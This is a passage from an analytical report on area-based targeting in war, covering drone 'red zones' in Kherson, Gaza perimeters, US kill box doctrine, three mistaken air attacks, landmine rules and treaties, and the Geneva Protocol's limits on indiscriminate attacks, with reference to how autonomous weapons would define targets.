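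Other people do not know where the boundary is. This was the main complaint about the kill zones and the perimeter, and the yellow blocks only partly solved it. Sunghay said of the yellow line that "nobody clearly knows exactly where it starts, where it ends", or when it moves. There is now a second boundary, the "Orange Line". UN Geneva (2026) reports that a spokesman for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, blamed the number of killings on uncertainty about these moving boundaries and on a lack of accountability.

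Unclear boundaries are the easiest to fix of the reasons civilians get caught in these zones. An army could build a continuous fence, leave it in place and publish the coordinates. But evidence from Kherson suggests that this would help less than one might hope. Residents there could view a map of the red zone on their phones, yet they still used a road they knew was so dangerous that they called it "the road of death".

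They did so because many people enter a dangerous area for food, work or rescue. Drone attacks had closed most of the grocery stores in Antonivka and Dniprovskyi by November 2024, so residents had to travel further for food, sometimes through the red zone. Petro, who was 67, ran a shop in Antonivka with his wife. He already knew the danger, and he normally dropped her some distance away and let her walk the rest because he was afraid of drones. One afternoon in August he drove closer to pick her up. An operator followed their van for 500 metres and dropped a munition on the roof above the driver's seat. Petro died of his injuries.

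Rescuers have even less choice, because each attack gives them a new reason to go in. In October 2024, shelling wounded a woman in the village of Veletenske, and a drone hit the ambulance that came for her. When a second ambulance arrived, another drone set it on fire and the driver burned to death. The channels boasted of keeping rescuers away from the wounded.

In Gaza the authorities drew people into dangerous areas. In 2025 American contractors handed out food at sites in territory under Israeli military control. One soldier told Haaretz that the army fired machine guns, grenade launchers and mortars at crowds who were waiting for the sites to open and posed no threat. Israel's leaders condemned the report, and NPR's *Israel’s leaders slam a news report on a Gaza ‘killing field’* (2025) notes that NPR had not independently confirmed it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, objected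 to the arrangement, saying that any operation that "channels desperate civilians into militarized zones is inherently unsafe".

The UN does not break down its death counts by why people were in the zone, so it's hard to know which reason matters most, but each needs a different remedy. Clear markings help people who don't know the boundary. People who cannot leave need transport and somewhere safe to live. People who come in for bread or to collect the wounded will keep coming while they need to, and they are protected only if the person with the weapon recognises what they are doing.

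### What the operators could see

Poor visibility played a part in the night-time shootings in Vietnam, but the operators in Kherson had live video. The commission reviewed hundreds of recordings and found that the victims were plainly visible, mostly in daylight. Some operators waited for a car to stop and the passengers to open the doors before they dropped the explosive.

In September 2024, a drone tracked and attacked Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, as she cycled towards central Kherson. The explosion broke her leg and left a metal fragment in her neck. A Telegram channel then posted an image from the drone's video with a caption saying that Ukrainian soldiers ride bicycles. Whoever wrote the caption presented a civilian as a combatant after the attack, much as American units did when they reported dead farmers as guerrillas.

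An obvious objection to drawing lessons about target definitions from Kherson is that, according to the commission, the operators meant to kill civilians in order to spread terror. CIR's *‘Human safari’*, an investigation that plotted verified attacks against one of the red-zone maps, raises the possibility that units were using residents for live training. If either explanation is right, the attacks did not result from a faulty description of enemy soldiers, and a more carefully worded instruction would not have saved anyone.

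Israel's perimeter is a better example of a definition that fails to serve its stated purpose, which was to stop attackers. The sergeant's rule required soldiers to tell men from women and children, so they must often have been able to see the people they were shooting at fairly well. They used that view to check age and sex, which are poor proxies for being a fighter. A sharper telescope would have helped them apply the rule more accurately, but the rule would still have made targets of men who had come in unarmed and without knowing there was a line.

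Better sensors reduce mistakes in applying a definition, such as taking a tractor for a tank, but they cannot correct the definition itself. This matters for drones that select targets on board, with no operator watching the video. On 31 October 2024, a man named Vitaliy was driving through Antonivka to the hospital where his mother was having chemotherapy when a drone tore the back wheel off his car. If an autonomous drone had been programmed to strike any moving vehicle in the red zone, a perfect camera would only have made it more likely to hit him.

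## What does a kill box permit, and how have attacks inside such areas gone wrong?

In American doctrine, a kill box is a mapped area where, once a commander has opened it, pilots can attack ground targets without calling the headquarters that set it up. The box does not establish what is inside it, so pilots still have to identify each target.

The armed services' current manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution. Public information about kill boxes comes from earlier editions, joint doctrine and official articles, and some procedures may have changed since.

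### From a grid to a permission

*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the kill box to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany divided the map into a grid to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War, the air forces used a similar grid to hunt Iraqi ground forces beyond the area where ground commanders controlled air attacks. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes how pilots known as killer scouts passed on target information and kept arriving aircraft out of one another's way. Each square was about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) long, or 30 minutes of latitude (the article mistakenly says 30 degrees). At this stage the boxes mainly organised air traffic.

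For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners called every square on the theatre's map a kill box, whether or not anyone could attack there. A controller might send a plane to one to refuel. Only the word "open" indicated anything about permission to shoot. Officers who reviewed the war recommended reserving the term for places where aircraft had something to attack. Some also thought the term was too barbaric, but it remained in use.

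In a 2005 draft of the first kill box manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center noted that the term had an official definition but no formal doctrine. The manual changed the meaning of "kill box" from a square on a grid to a permission that a commander grants for a particular place and time. A year later, the Secretary of Defense ordered a separate worldwide grid, the Global Area Reference System, so that people could describe a location without calling it a kill box.

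The edges of most boxes now follow that grid. The 2009 edition of the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Employment* gives three standard sizes, roughly 44, 22 and 7.5 kilometres on a side. Even the smallest covers about 56 square kilometres, more than the red zone on the Kherson map. Planners can also set the edges along a river or ridge, or draw a circle around a point.

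### What an open box waives

The theatre commander normally lets subordinates set up kill boxes. A land commander can set them up within the area assigned to the land forces, and the air commander can do so in areas not assigned to anyone else. A box is open from its start time until someone closes or cancels it. The commander can also close part of it, for example when friendly troops there need close air support, because such attacks require detailed coordination.

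A kill box is either blue or purple. In a blue box, aircraft may attack, but artillery may not fire into or through the airspace without arranging it first. In a purple box, both may attack, usually at different heights. If the floor is 12,000 feet, aircraft stay above it and shells stay below. The first crewed flight to arrive is normally responsible for keeping the other flights apart.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2006), an open kill box allows attacks without further coordination with the commander who set it up and without "terminal attack control", in which a controller, often on the ground, clears each aircraft to release its weapons. All other requirements for an attack still apply.

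| Step before an attack | In an open kill box |
|---|---|
| Call the headquarters that set up the box | Waived |
| Get a controller's clearance for each attack | Waived |
| Keep clear of other aircraft in the box | Required |
| Follow the commander's target priorities | Required |
| Positively identify the target | Required |
| Estimate the harm to civilians | Required |
| Follow the rules of engagement | Required |

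The Air Land Sea Application Center's 2009 manual states that opening a kill box does not by itself authorise anyone to attack. That authority comes from the crew's mission orders. On paper, the kill box therefore avoids what happened in Vietnam's free-fire zones, where waiving the need for clearance to fire led to a presumption that anyone inside was hostile.

The design still has weaknesses. The manual lists fourteen considerations for planners, including radio frequencies, the paths of shells and the location of special forces. None of them concerns the location of civilians, although planners have to follow the rules of engagement and can put no-fire areas inside a box. Planners should also look for engagement criteria that are "unduly restrictive" and request changes. The standard for identifying targets can therefore loosen without any change to the box on the map.

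Crews can also be wrong about whether a box is open. Fillman and DeFore report that the software for distributing the official airspace order had no working code for a kill box, because the services had never upgraded its 2004 message format. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual contained instructions that the computers could not carry out. When the services tested a workaround in 2021, they found that staff still had to track each box's status by hand. At the start of a large war, the airspace order might change twelve times a day.

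### Three attacks

Investigators have examined three attacks in which American or NATO aircrews relied on a belief about who was in an area. One was in a city where ground forces had called for air support, one in a no-fly zone, and one on a road in Kosovo. None was in the kind of kill box the manuals describe, which did not exist before 2005. The Kosovo attack comes closest, because NATO was using the old kill box grid there and the pilots were searching for moving ground forces, which is what kill boxes are for.

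The cases are therefore relevant to the reasoning that kill boxes depend on, but they can't show how often crews in a real box get it wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry when a pilot recognizes that a convoy is made up of tractors and doesn't attack, so correct decisions of this kind go uncounted.

### Nasiriyah, 2003

On 23 March 2003, the fourth day of the invasion of Iraq, a battalion of US Marines set out to capture two bridges at Nasiriyah, one over the Euphrates on the southern side of the city and one over the Saddam Canal to the north. According to Marine Corps University's *Battle of An-Nasiriyah*, the plan was for Company B to go first, circle east around the most dangerous street and cover the northern bridge while Company C took it.

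Company B crossed the river and turned east onto open ground, where its vehicles broke through a thin crust and sank into several feet of silt and sewage. Radios were failing across the battalion. Captain Daniel Wittnam, who commanded Company C, crossed the river next, saw no sign of Company B and concluded that it had driven straight on to the northern bridge. He led his company there under heavy fire, and it ended up alone on the far side of the canal.

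At about one o'clock he reached the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Rickey Grabowski, by radio and told him that he held the bridge. Hardly anyone else heard the message, and then the radio failed again.

Captain Dennis Santare, the air controller with Company B, was one of those who hadn't. He believed that his company was still in front and that only Iraqis were north of the canal. This had been true under the plan until Wittnam drove past. Company B was taking heavy fire from that direction, so Santare called for help on the emergency frequency and got two A-10s, jets built to destroy tanks. He could see neither the jets nor the vehicles their pilots were describing. They used smoke from a burning vehicle north of the bridge as a reference point, and nobody realised that the vehicle was one of Company C's. Santare cleared the pilots to attack anything north of the canal.

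That was an improvised area-based target definition. The city was officially a restricted fire area, where planners had arranged no air strikes in advance to avoid the risk of harming civilians. Like everywhere else in Iraq, Nasiriyah also lay in one of the squares that planners had labelled kill boxes, but the pilots were working for a controller, not searching for targets in an open kill box.

The jets attacked for about 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*. When some Marines loaded their wounded into armoured vehicles and drove south, the pilots mistook them for an Iraqi column that intelligence reports had warned about. Santare approved that attack too. The shooting stopped after a lieutenant in Company C found a radio with a long antenna and reached the battalion.

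Eighteen Marines died in the day's fighting. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that the official investigation attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire and could not determine what killed the other ten. At least eight Marines testified that they had seen comrades hit as the jets struck.

Santare cleared the attack without the battalion commander's approval, which the battalion's orders required when a controller could see neither the aircraft nor the target. The investigating board called this breach the direct cause, since the commander, Grabowski, knew where Company C was. Santare later said, "I felt that if I did not act, Marines would die." He thought it would take far too long to reach Grabowski, if anyone could.

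The board seems right about the cause, but if Santare had followed the order and failed to reach Grabowski, he would have had to leave real Iraqi positions alone while they fired on his company. The order was meant to reduce mistaken strikes, even if that meant missing some real targets, in exactly this situation, where nobody present could see what the jets were about to hit.

Santare did ask Company B's commander whether the company was still the lead unit, and the commander said yes. Later Santare thought he saw American Humvees ahead, so he told the pilots to stop and asked again. He got the same answer and let the pilots continue. The commander was standing in the same place with the same broken radios, so his answers gave Santare no new information.

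The board held that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. Many Marines disagreed, because their amphibious vehicles have a distinctive outline and one pilot had recognised white pickup trucks. But anti-aircraft fire kept the jets high, and commanders had ruled out marking the vehicles with flags or orange panels. Company C fired flares to signal the jets to stop, but the pilots did not recognise the signal.

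### The Black Hawks, 1994

After the 1991 war, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the north of Iraq to protect the Kurds. This rule was narrower than "anything north of the canal" because it depended on an aircraft's nationality as well as its location. Pilots couldn't tell nationality from location, so they had to identify each aircraft they found.

Each day, F-15 fighters were to enter the zone before any other aircraft and "sanitize" it by searching for hostile aircraft with radar. A pilot who believed he was first therefore had a reason to suspect anything already flying there.

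On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were already in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when US F-15s arrived. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The F-15 pilots didn't know the helicopters were there, although the crew of the AWACS, the radar plane supporting the day's flights, did. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative agency, GAO, describes how the pilots shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

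Unlike Santare's belief, which had slowly gone out of date, the pilots' belief was already false when they arrived, because the Army and the Air Force ran their flights separately. Officials added the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily flying orders only after the shootdown.

The pilots had several chances to identify the helicopters correctly. They tried to do so electronically but got no usable answer. They reported this twice to the AWACS crew, and nobody mentioned the Black Hawks. Each pilot then flew past once to look, but too fast, too high or too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Hinds, a type that Iraq flew. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him.

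The pilots skipped one check entirely. They did not call the Airborne Command Element, the command post aboard the AWACS, which had the authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to it. The director of operations had repeated the instruction about a week earlier, because other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the command post to break off an intercept. The Air Force's accident board did not discuss the missing call because it had concluded that the command post already knew about the intercept. GAO thought the omission mattered. Officials from the operation told GAO's investigators that the pilots had lacked discipline and had no reason to hurry.

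This case is evidence against treating human identification as a reliable safeguard. The rules required the pilots to identify their targets, and they tried to. But they expected to find Iraqis, and one quick look was unlikely to change their minds at a distance where friend and enemy look much alike.

### The Djakovica road, 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop the country's forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. On 14 April, NATO aircraft hit vehicles near the town of Djakovica and killed dozens of displaced Albanians. A committee later reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

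According to the committee's reconstruction, at about 10:30 an F-16 pilot saw a line of burning villages that seemed to be advancing south-east. Near the newest fire were three dark green vehicles of the same shape. He concluded that Serb forces were moving down the valley and burning each village as they reached it, and at about 11:10 he bombed the lead vehicle. He passed on the coordinates and a description of the threat, and left to refuel.

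Other crews took over. A second F-16 dropped a bomb at 11:48 on large vehicles near some buildings. A third aircraft found a long convoy on the main road out of Djakovica. Its crew verified the convoy as Yugoslav army at 12:16 and bombed it three minutes later. Two Jaguar jets also attacked but missed. The first pilot was back by 12:35 and dropped three more bombs over the next ten minutes.

At about 12:40, someone raised a doubt because Serb convoys did not usually travel in such numbers. At around 13:00, an order went out to suspend the attacks until somebody could verify the target.

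The first pilot's theory about the villages may well have been correct. But when soldiers burn people out of their homes, those people fill the nearby roads, so each new fire made it less safe to assume that a convoy was military. The crews took the fires as evidence of soldiers on the road and seem to have given little weight to the refugees.

The crews judged the vehicles with the naked eye from 15,000 feet, above the Yugoslav air defences, and did not take a closer look. NATO said the size, colour, spacing and speed of the vehicles looked military from that height, although on the cockpit video they looked like tractors. Human Rights Watch, which the committee quoted, argued that NATO had assumed the targets were military instead of positively identifying them. NATO later told its pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones.

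The committee accepted that the crews would have benefited from examining the convoy from a lower altitude, but it did not find the recklessness needed for a criminal charge and recommended no investigation. It also credited the crews with stopping as soon as they became aware of civilians. That credit is a little generous, because the committee's own timeline puts the first doubt about 20 minutes before the order to suspend, and bombs may still have been falling during that time.

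### Taking the crew out of the box

In these three attacks the crews hit much of what they aimed at, so more accurate weapons would not have saved anyone. Rasmussen (2007), a US Navy commander, reports in his thesis *The Wrong Target* that bombs typically missed by more than 3,300 feet in the Second World War and by less than ten feet in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. He argues that the ability to tell friend from enemy has not improved as much. In December 2006, an American pilot in Afghanistan followed procedure, used satellite coordinates from a controller, received clearance and bombed a trench full of British Royal Marines, killing one of them.

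Machines might do better than people at parts of target identification. Software that could recognise the outline of an American amphibious vehicle might have identified Company C from a height at which two pilots did not. At Djakovica, the camera apparently gave a more accurate picture than the pilots' eyes. A fair comparison is between autonomous weapons and real crews, who do not always look carefully.

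But recognition helps only if the instructions make use of it, and good instructions would have been hard to write for Djakovica. Serb forces were reportedly using civilian vehicles, so even identifying a vehicle as a tractor would not have shown whether it was a military target. A remark about the usual size of Serb convoys finally interrupted the attack, but nobody would probably have thought to include convoy size in a target profile beforehand. Santare's glimpse of what he took for Humvees was a similar clue, and asking someone who knew more would have saved lives.

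The manual can waive so much coordination inside a kill box because it leaves identification to the aircrew, who are on the spot and can hold their fire. For them, the box limits where they may attack. If a commander gives the same coordinates to a weapon that searches for targets by itself, as some missiles can, the box becomes part of the target definition, and the target profile has to supply the rest. A bread van that a pilot would have looked at and left alone is then safe only if the profile excludes it.

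The duty to identify targets could pass to the commander who opens the kill box, but that commander is badly placed to take it on. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center's 2009 manual, kill boxes are particularly useful where the locations of targets are "imprecise or unknown". The commander opens the box because nobody has found the targets yet, and relies on someone to look at them when they appear.

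## What do mines show about weapons that strike whatever enters an area?

Unlike an open kill box, a minefield has no pilot to look at whatever enters it. The soldier who lays a mine chooses the place and the trigger, then leaves, and may never find out who set it off. That makes the victim-triggered mine the simplest autonomous weapon, and the ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Governments have been writing rules for mines since 1907, so there is a long record of what happens when a weapon is set to strike whatever enters an area, and of how people have tried to fix the problems.

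Armies use mines mostly for area denial, which means making ground dangerous to enter. A minefield works if an enemy column spots it and turns back, even though nothing explodes. In that sense the commander is targeting the ground, like troops who shell a crossroads to keep it closed. But mines close the ground by hitting whoever crosses it, and a farmer walking to her field sets one off as easily as an infantryman does.

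Activation is easiest to identify in the American mines that aircraft and artillery scatter. GAO's *U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* quotes the Army's field manual on how they work. Each mine receives two arming signals at launch and, after a delay that lets its dispenser get clear, tests its own circuits. About one in 200 fails the test and self-destructs. The rest stay active until something triggers them or a timer runs out.

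### What sets a mine off

A mine's target profile consists entirely of the conditions that trigger it. A toddler is heavy enough to set off a typical anti-personnel mine, and other anti-personnel mines throw out trip wires. Most people can walk over an anti-vehicle mine unharmed, and some newer anti-vehicle mines respond to the change a large vehicle makes in the surrounding magnetic field.

| Trigger | What it should ignore | Civilians it can still strike |
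|---|---|---|
| Foot pressure, about 10 kg | Small animals | Anyone who walks there |
| Vehicle weight, about 150 kg | People on foot | People in cars, tractors and buses |
| Magnetic signal of a large vehicle | People on foot, wooden carts | People in lorries, buses and other large vehicles |

Each step down the table removes some civilians from S, the set of things that meet the written definition, but none of the triggers tests whether something belongs to T, the set of lawful targets. A better sensor may bring S closer to T for vehicles, because a tank is far heavier than a car and contains far more metal. No comparable physical difference separates a soldier from a farmer. Raising the pressure threshold would spare only children, and a pressure sensor can't detect that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, because his weight hasn't changed.

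Even mines with magnetic triggers can end up in the wrong place. In March 2026, during the Iran war, mines of this type appeared near the city of Shiraz. Four munitions experts identified them from photographs as American BLU-91/Bs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the United States is the only party to the war known to have them. US Central Command declined to comment.

There was a sensible military reason to put the mines there. In *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) point out that Iran was still firing missiles after heavy bombing, probably by moving launchers in and out of underground bases. Mines could destroy the launchers or close the roads they used. The bases are also inside large, guarded perimeters, so mining them should endanger far fewer civilians than mining ordinary roads.

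But a video showed several of the mines lying in a village, about two kilometres from the entrance to one base. According to CBS News, Iranian state television reported that the mines had killed several people and that some had exploded when people handled them. Western reporters could not verify the deaths. If the reports are right, mines designed not to be set off by people on foot killed people who picked them up.

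### Who gets hurt, and when

The *Landmine Monitor*, an annual count by campaigners for a ban, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most in five years. About 84 percent were civilians, half of them children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). At least 1,955 of the 6,929 died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same figures. In 2024, the total was 6,279, of whom 90 percent were civilians, according to UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025).

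These figures include unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, so they overstate the harm from mines alone. Armies at war also tend to keep quiet about their own losses, which probably makes the civilian share look too high. But many victims in places like rural Myanmar must go unrecorded.

We should still expect a high share of mine victims to be civilians. A pressure plate can't distinguish civilians from combatants, just as the helicopter crews in the Mekong Delta didn't, so the mix of victims will roughly match the mix of people who walk there.

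That mix changes when the fighting stops. Syria recorded 1,602 casualties in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, although the Assad government had fallen in December 2024. Families were returning to areas full of mines and leftover ordnance. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who helped write the *Monitor*, called it "a post-war crisis". Once a war is over, T is empty, but S still contains everyone heavy enough to press the plate. Every casualty from then on is a false inclusion, even though the mine is working as designed.

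Clearing mined ground is slow. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a British clearance charity. That is an average of about one mine for every 1,400 square metres, and deminers have to check all of it, so a few mines can keep a farmer off a large field for years.

### Mines with a timer

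One way to keep mines from outlasting a war is to limit how long they work. American scatterable mines have a self-destruct mechanism that blows them up after a set time, such as four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If that fails, the battery should run out within 90 to 120 days, which deactivates the mine.

The Pentagon office in charge of these mines told GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99 percent of the time. American forces reported using about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, so at that rate about 12 should have failed. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

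| Source of the failure rate | Rate | Failures among 118,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon programme office | 0.01% | 12 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 2,360–5,900 |
| Contractor's count, one Kuwaiti sector only | At least 1.7% | At least 1,977 |

The Pentagon disputed the contractor's count of 1,977 mines, which includes 746 of a type that American forces say they never fired. Without those, 1,231 remain, about a hundred times the number predicted for the whole war. The Department of Defense (2004) also complained that GAO had exaggerated the failure rate by confusing mines with other unexploded ordnance. That complaint is fair for parts of GAO's report, but the count of 1,977 excludes other ordnance. The Army's own manual also agrees much more closely with the contractor than with the programme office.

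A mine that fails to self-destruct may still be harmless. In one test of the Volcano mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could still explode. Most of the others should eventually be disabled when their batteries run down. According to Good Morning America, the Pentagon said in 2020 that a mine had a six-in-a-million chance of remaining active after its set time.

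I would not put much weight on a number that small, and neither should a commander.

The programme office had told GAO that almost 67,000 mines were tested at a proving ground and none stayed live. With 95 percent confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 45 in a million, and only on similar ground. Army manuals warn that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and vegetation. The contractor's staff in Kuwait also described what they took to be air-dropped American mines exploding by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

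Timers probably prevent many deaths in the long run. They do less to reopen the land, because a deminer can't tell a deactivated mine from a live one by looking. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told AFP that deminers must treat any explosive object as something that may explode, and that self-deactivation is "not enough" (The Moscow Times, 2024). Until its timer runs out, a mine strikes the same people as one without a timer.

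A time limit also helps only people who know where the mines are. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines, the family that includes the BLU-91/B, without recording them. American units then found themselves driving through their own side's minefields.

### A century of repairs

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, sea mines broke loose from their moorings and sank merchant ships that had no part in the fighting. The first treaty on mines, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, required anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and unanchored ones to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Navies also had to warn shipping of the danger zones once they stopped watching them, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". The convention banned mining an enemy's coast solely to stop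 commercial shipping, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose.

Protocol II of 1980, part of a UN convention on conventional weapons, extended the approach to land. Armies could lay mines by hand in a town away from the fighting only if they put them close to an enemy military objective or protected civilians with measures such as signs, sentries or fences. They could scatter mines from a distance only in an area that was a military objective or contained military objectives, and they had to record the location accurately or fit each mine with a way to neutralise it. The rule on areas containing military objectives was loose, since one depot might qualify a whole valley, although the protocol separately banned indiscriminate use. The protocol also applied mainly to wars between states, although many of the worst minefields were in civil wars.

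Governments amended the protocol in 1996 to cover civil wars and tighten the limits. An army that laid long-lived anti-personnel mines had to fence and mark the area, post soldiers to monitor it, and clear it before leaving. Unfenced mines needed self-destruct timers. At most one in ten could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand could still work as a mine after 120 days. Out of 118,000 mines, up to 11,800 could fail to self-destruct in time, and up to 118 could still work after 120 days.

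These rules depended on the army that laid the mines to repair fences, keep maps and post sentries, and an army in retreat stops doing this. The next year, most of the world's governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines instead of regulating their use. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", even if the mine is fenced or stays active only briefly. A complete ban is also easier to check, because inspectors who find such a mine in a warehouse don't have to ask how anyone planned to use it.

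The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) lists American self-destructing anti-personnel mines as incompatible with the mine ban treaty and the Claymore as compatible. The Claymore, which sprays steel balls across the ground in front of it, has no self-destruct timer, but a soldier can watch that ground and fire it by hand. The same device would be illegal under the treaty if a trip wire set it off instead. The treaty therefore prohibits anti-personnel mines because their victims set them off, and the ICRC wants governments to apply similar reasoning to other autonomous weapons by banning those that target people.

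### Why anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful

The 1997 treaty still allows armies to lay anti-vehicle mines, partly because of how these mines are triggered. Most civilians in a minefield are on foot, and a working anti-vehicle mine should not go off when they walk over it. Armies also valued these mines more than anti-personnel mines because they stop tanks, so a treaty that banned them would probably have attracted fewer members.

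This compromise leaves gaps. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that anti-vehicle mines present similar risks because they don't discriminate between targets. A bus that runs over one may carry forty people. The treaty also permits an anti-vehicle mine with a device that explodes when somebody tries to move it, which in effect makes it a person-triggered weapon. The 1996 rules are also weaker for anti-vehicle mines, requiring scattered ones to self-destruct only "to the extent feasible".

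The Convention on Cluster Munitions, from 2008, took a different approach to selectivity. Cluster bombs and shells scatter smaller charges across an area. These should explode on landing, but many don't, and then they lie there like mines. In the Kuwaiti sector where the contractor found 1,977 American mines, it also found 117,845 of these duds. The convention bans most such weapons but exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

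- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

Here the weapon is acceptable partly because it has a sensor. A shell that releases two charges, each of which searches for a vehicle, avoids scattering explosives across a whole field. But the condition concerns only how many objects each charge strikes, so a charge meets it whether it strikes one bus or one tank. Whoever fires the shell still has to make sure that there are no buses in the area.

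### The return of anti-personnel mines

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty over the winter of 2025–26, citing the security situation in their region. All five are next to or near Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. After these departures and a few new members, the treaty binds 162 countries, according to ABC News.

Ukraine is a member and has tried to suspend the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls this attempt unlawful under the treaty's terms. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that thinks it may need these mines therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, which helps explain the timing of the five withdrawals.

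The United States never joined the ban. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that under President Biden it had limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 the Department of War (2025) dropped the geographic limit and let regional commanders authorise the mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Under this interim policy, every mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. The United States has in effect kept the 1996 approach, limiting how long mines stay active but setting no fixed limit on where they can be used.

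Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, argued in the same memo that mines slow an attacker, protect a unit's flanks, push enemy forces into places where other weapons can hit them, and reduce the number of soldiers needed to do this. This argument is strongest for a small country with a long border and a much larger neighbour. Such a country would also be laying mines on its own land, among its own citizens, so it has strong reason to fence them, map them and clear them afterwards.

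It might not get the chance, however, because an army is most likely to lose the ground where it most needs mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that the ban saves civilian lives and that the departures and new mine use seriously threaten it. Amnesty International USA says the American reversal will make the United States and its partners less safe by weakening the prohibition. A joint report after the Gulf War, which GAO quotes, found that American commanders were "afraid to use" mines because the mines might kill their own troops.

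Hegseth's memo also allows the services to buy area-denial systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. The Mine Ban Treaty would permit such a system if a soldier also had to fire each charge, as with a Claymore. But someone would then have to stay awake and watch the ground, and armies want mines largely because they spare soldiers that work.

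## When does the law allow an area to be treated as a target?

An army may attack an area when the ground itself is a military objective, such as a mountain pass that the enemy needs to cross, but it may not attack people just for being inside it. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*).

### Indiscriminate attacks

Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that can't be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. The attack must also be of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction. Firing blindly into farmland is therefore indiscriminate, but firing blindly into empty desert isn't, because there are no civilians or civilian objects there to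 hit.

Article 51(5)(a) comes closest to banning area-based target definitions outright. Attackers may not bombard a town, village or other place with a similar concentration of civilians as though it were a single military objective if it contains several that are "clearly separated and distinct".

*Naval War College situation* (Schmitt, 2024) reports on a workshop where military lawyers and academics worked through a fictional war. In one case, an armed group keeps its drones in a school gymnasium, several residential garages and a hospital's ambulance bay, all in the eastern half of a city. Its enemy might be able to attack the garages one at a time, if the other rules allowed it, but Article 51(5)(a) would prohibit shelling the eastern half of the city as a single target.

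The treaty sets no minimum distance for "clearly separated" objectives. Schmitt looks for separate physical structures. If an army uses enough of an airport, the whole airport may count as one objective, except for a purely civilian terminal in its own building.

Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. Canada, Germany and several other governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, according to declarations reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization. On this reading, a crew under fire at night is required to do less checking than one with an hour and a good camera.

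The bans on indiscriminate attacks, by contrast, are "absolute and not subject to feasibility" (ICRC, 2020). A commander may not shell a whole village on the grounds that it was too hard to find out what was in it.

### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

By Schmitt's count, 174 states had joined the Protocol by 2024. Andorra joined in 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). Russia and Ukraine are parties, but the United States and Israel are not.

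States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they believe the law requires it. Schmitt and Widmar (2014) write in *On Target* that the United States, Israel and other non-members accept nearly all of the Protocol's targeting rules as customary law.

| Rule in the Protocol | Does it bind states outside the treaty? |
|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives (Article 48) | Yes |
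| No indiscriminate attacks (51(4)) | Yes |
| No treating separate objectives in a town as one (51(5)(a)) | Yes, according to the ICRC |
| Test for a military objective (52(2)) | Yes |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt (50(1), 52(3)) | Disputed, though the United States now accepts a version |
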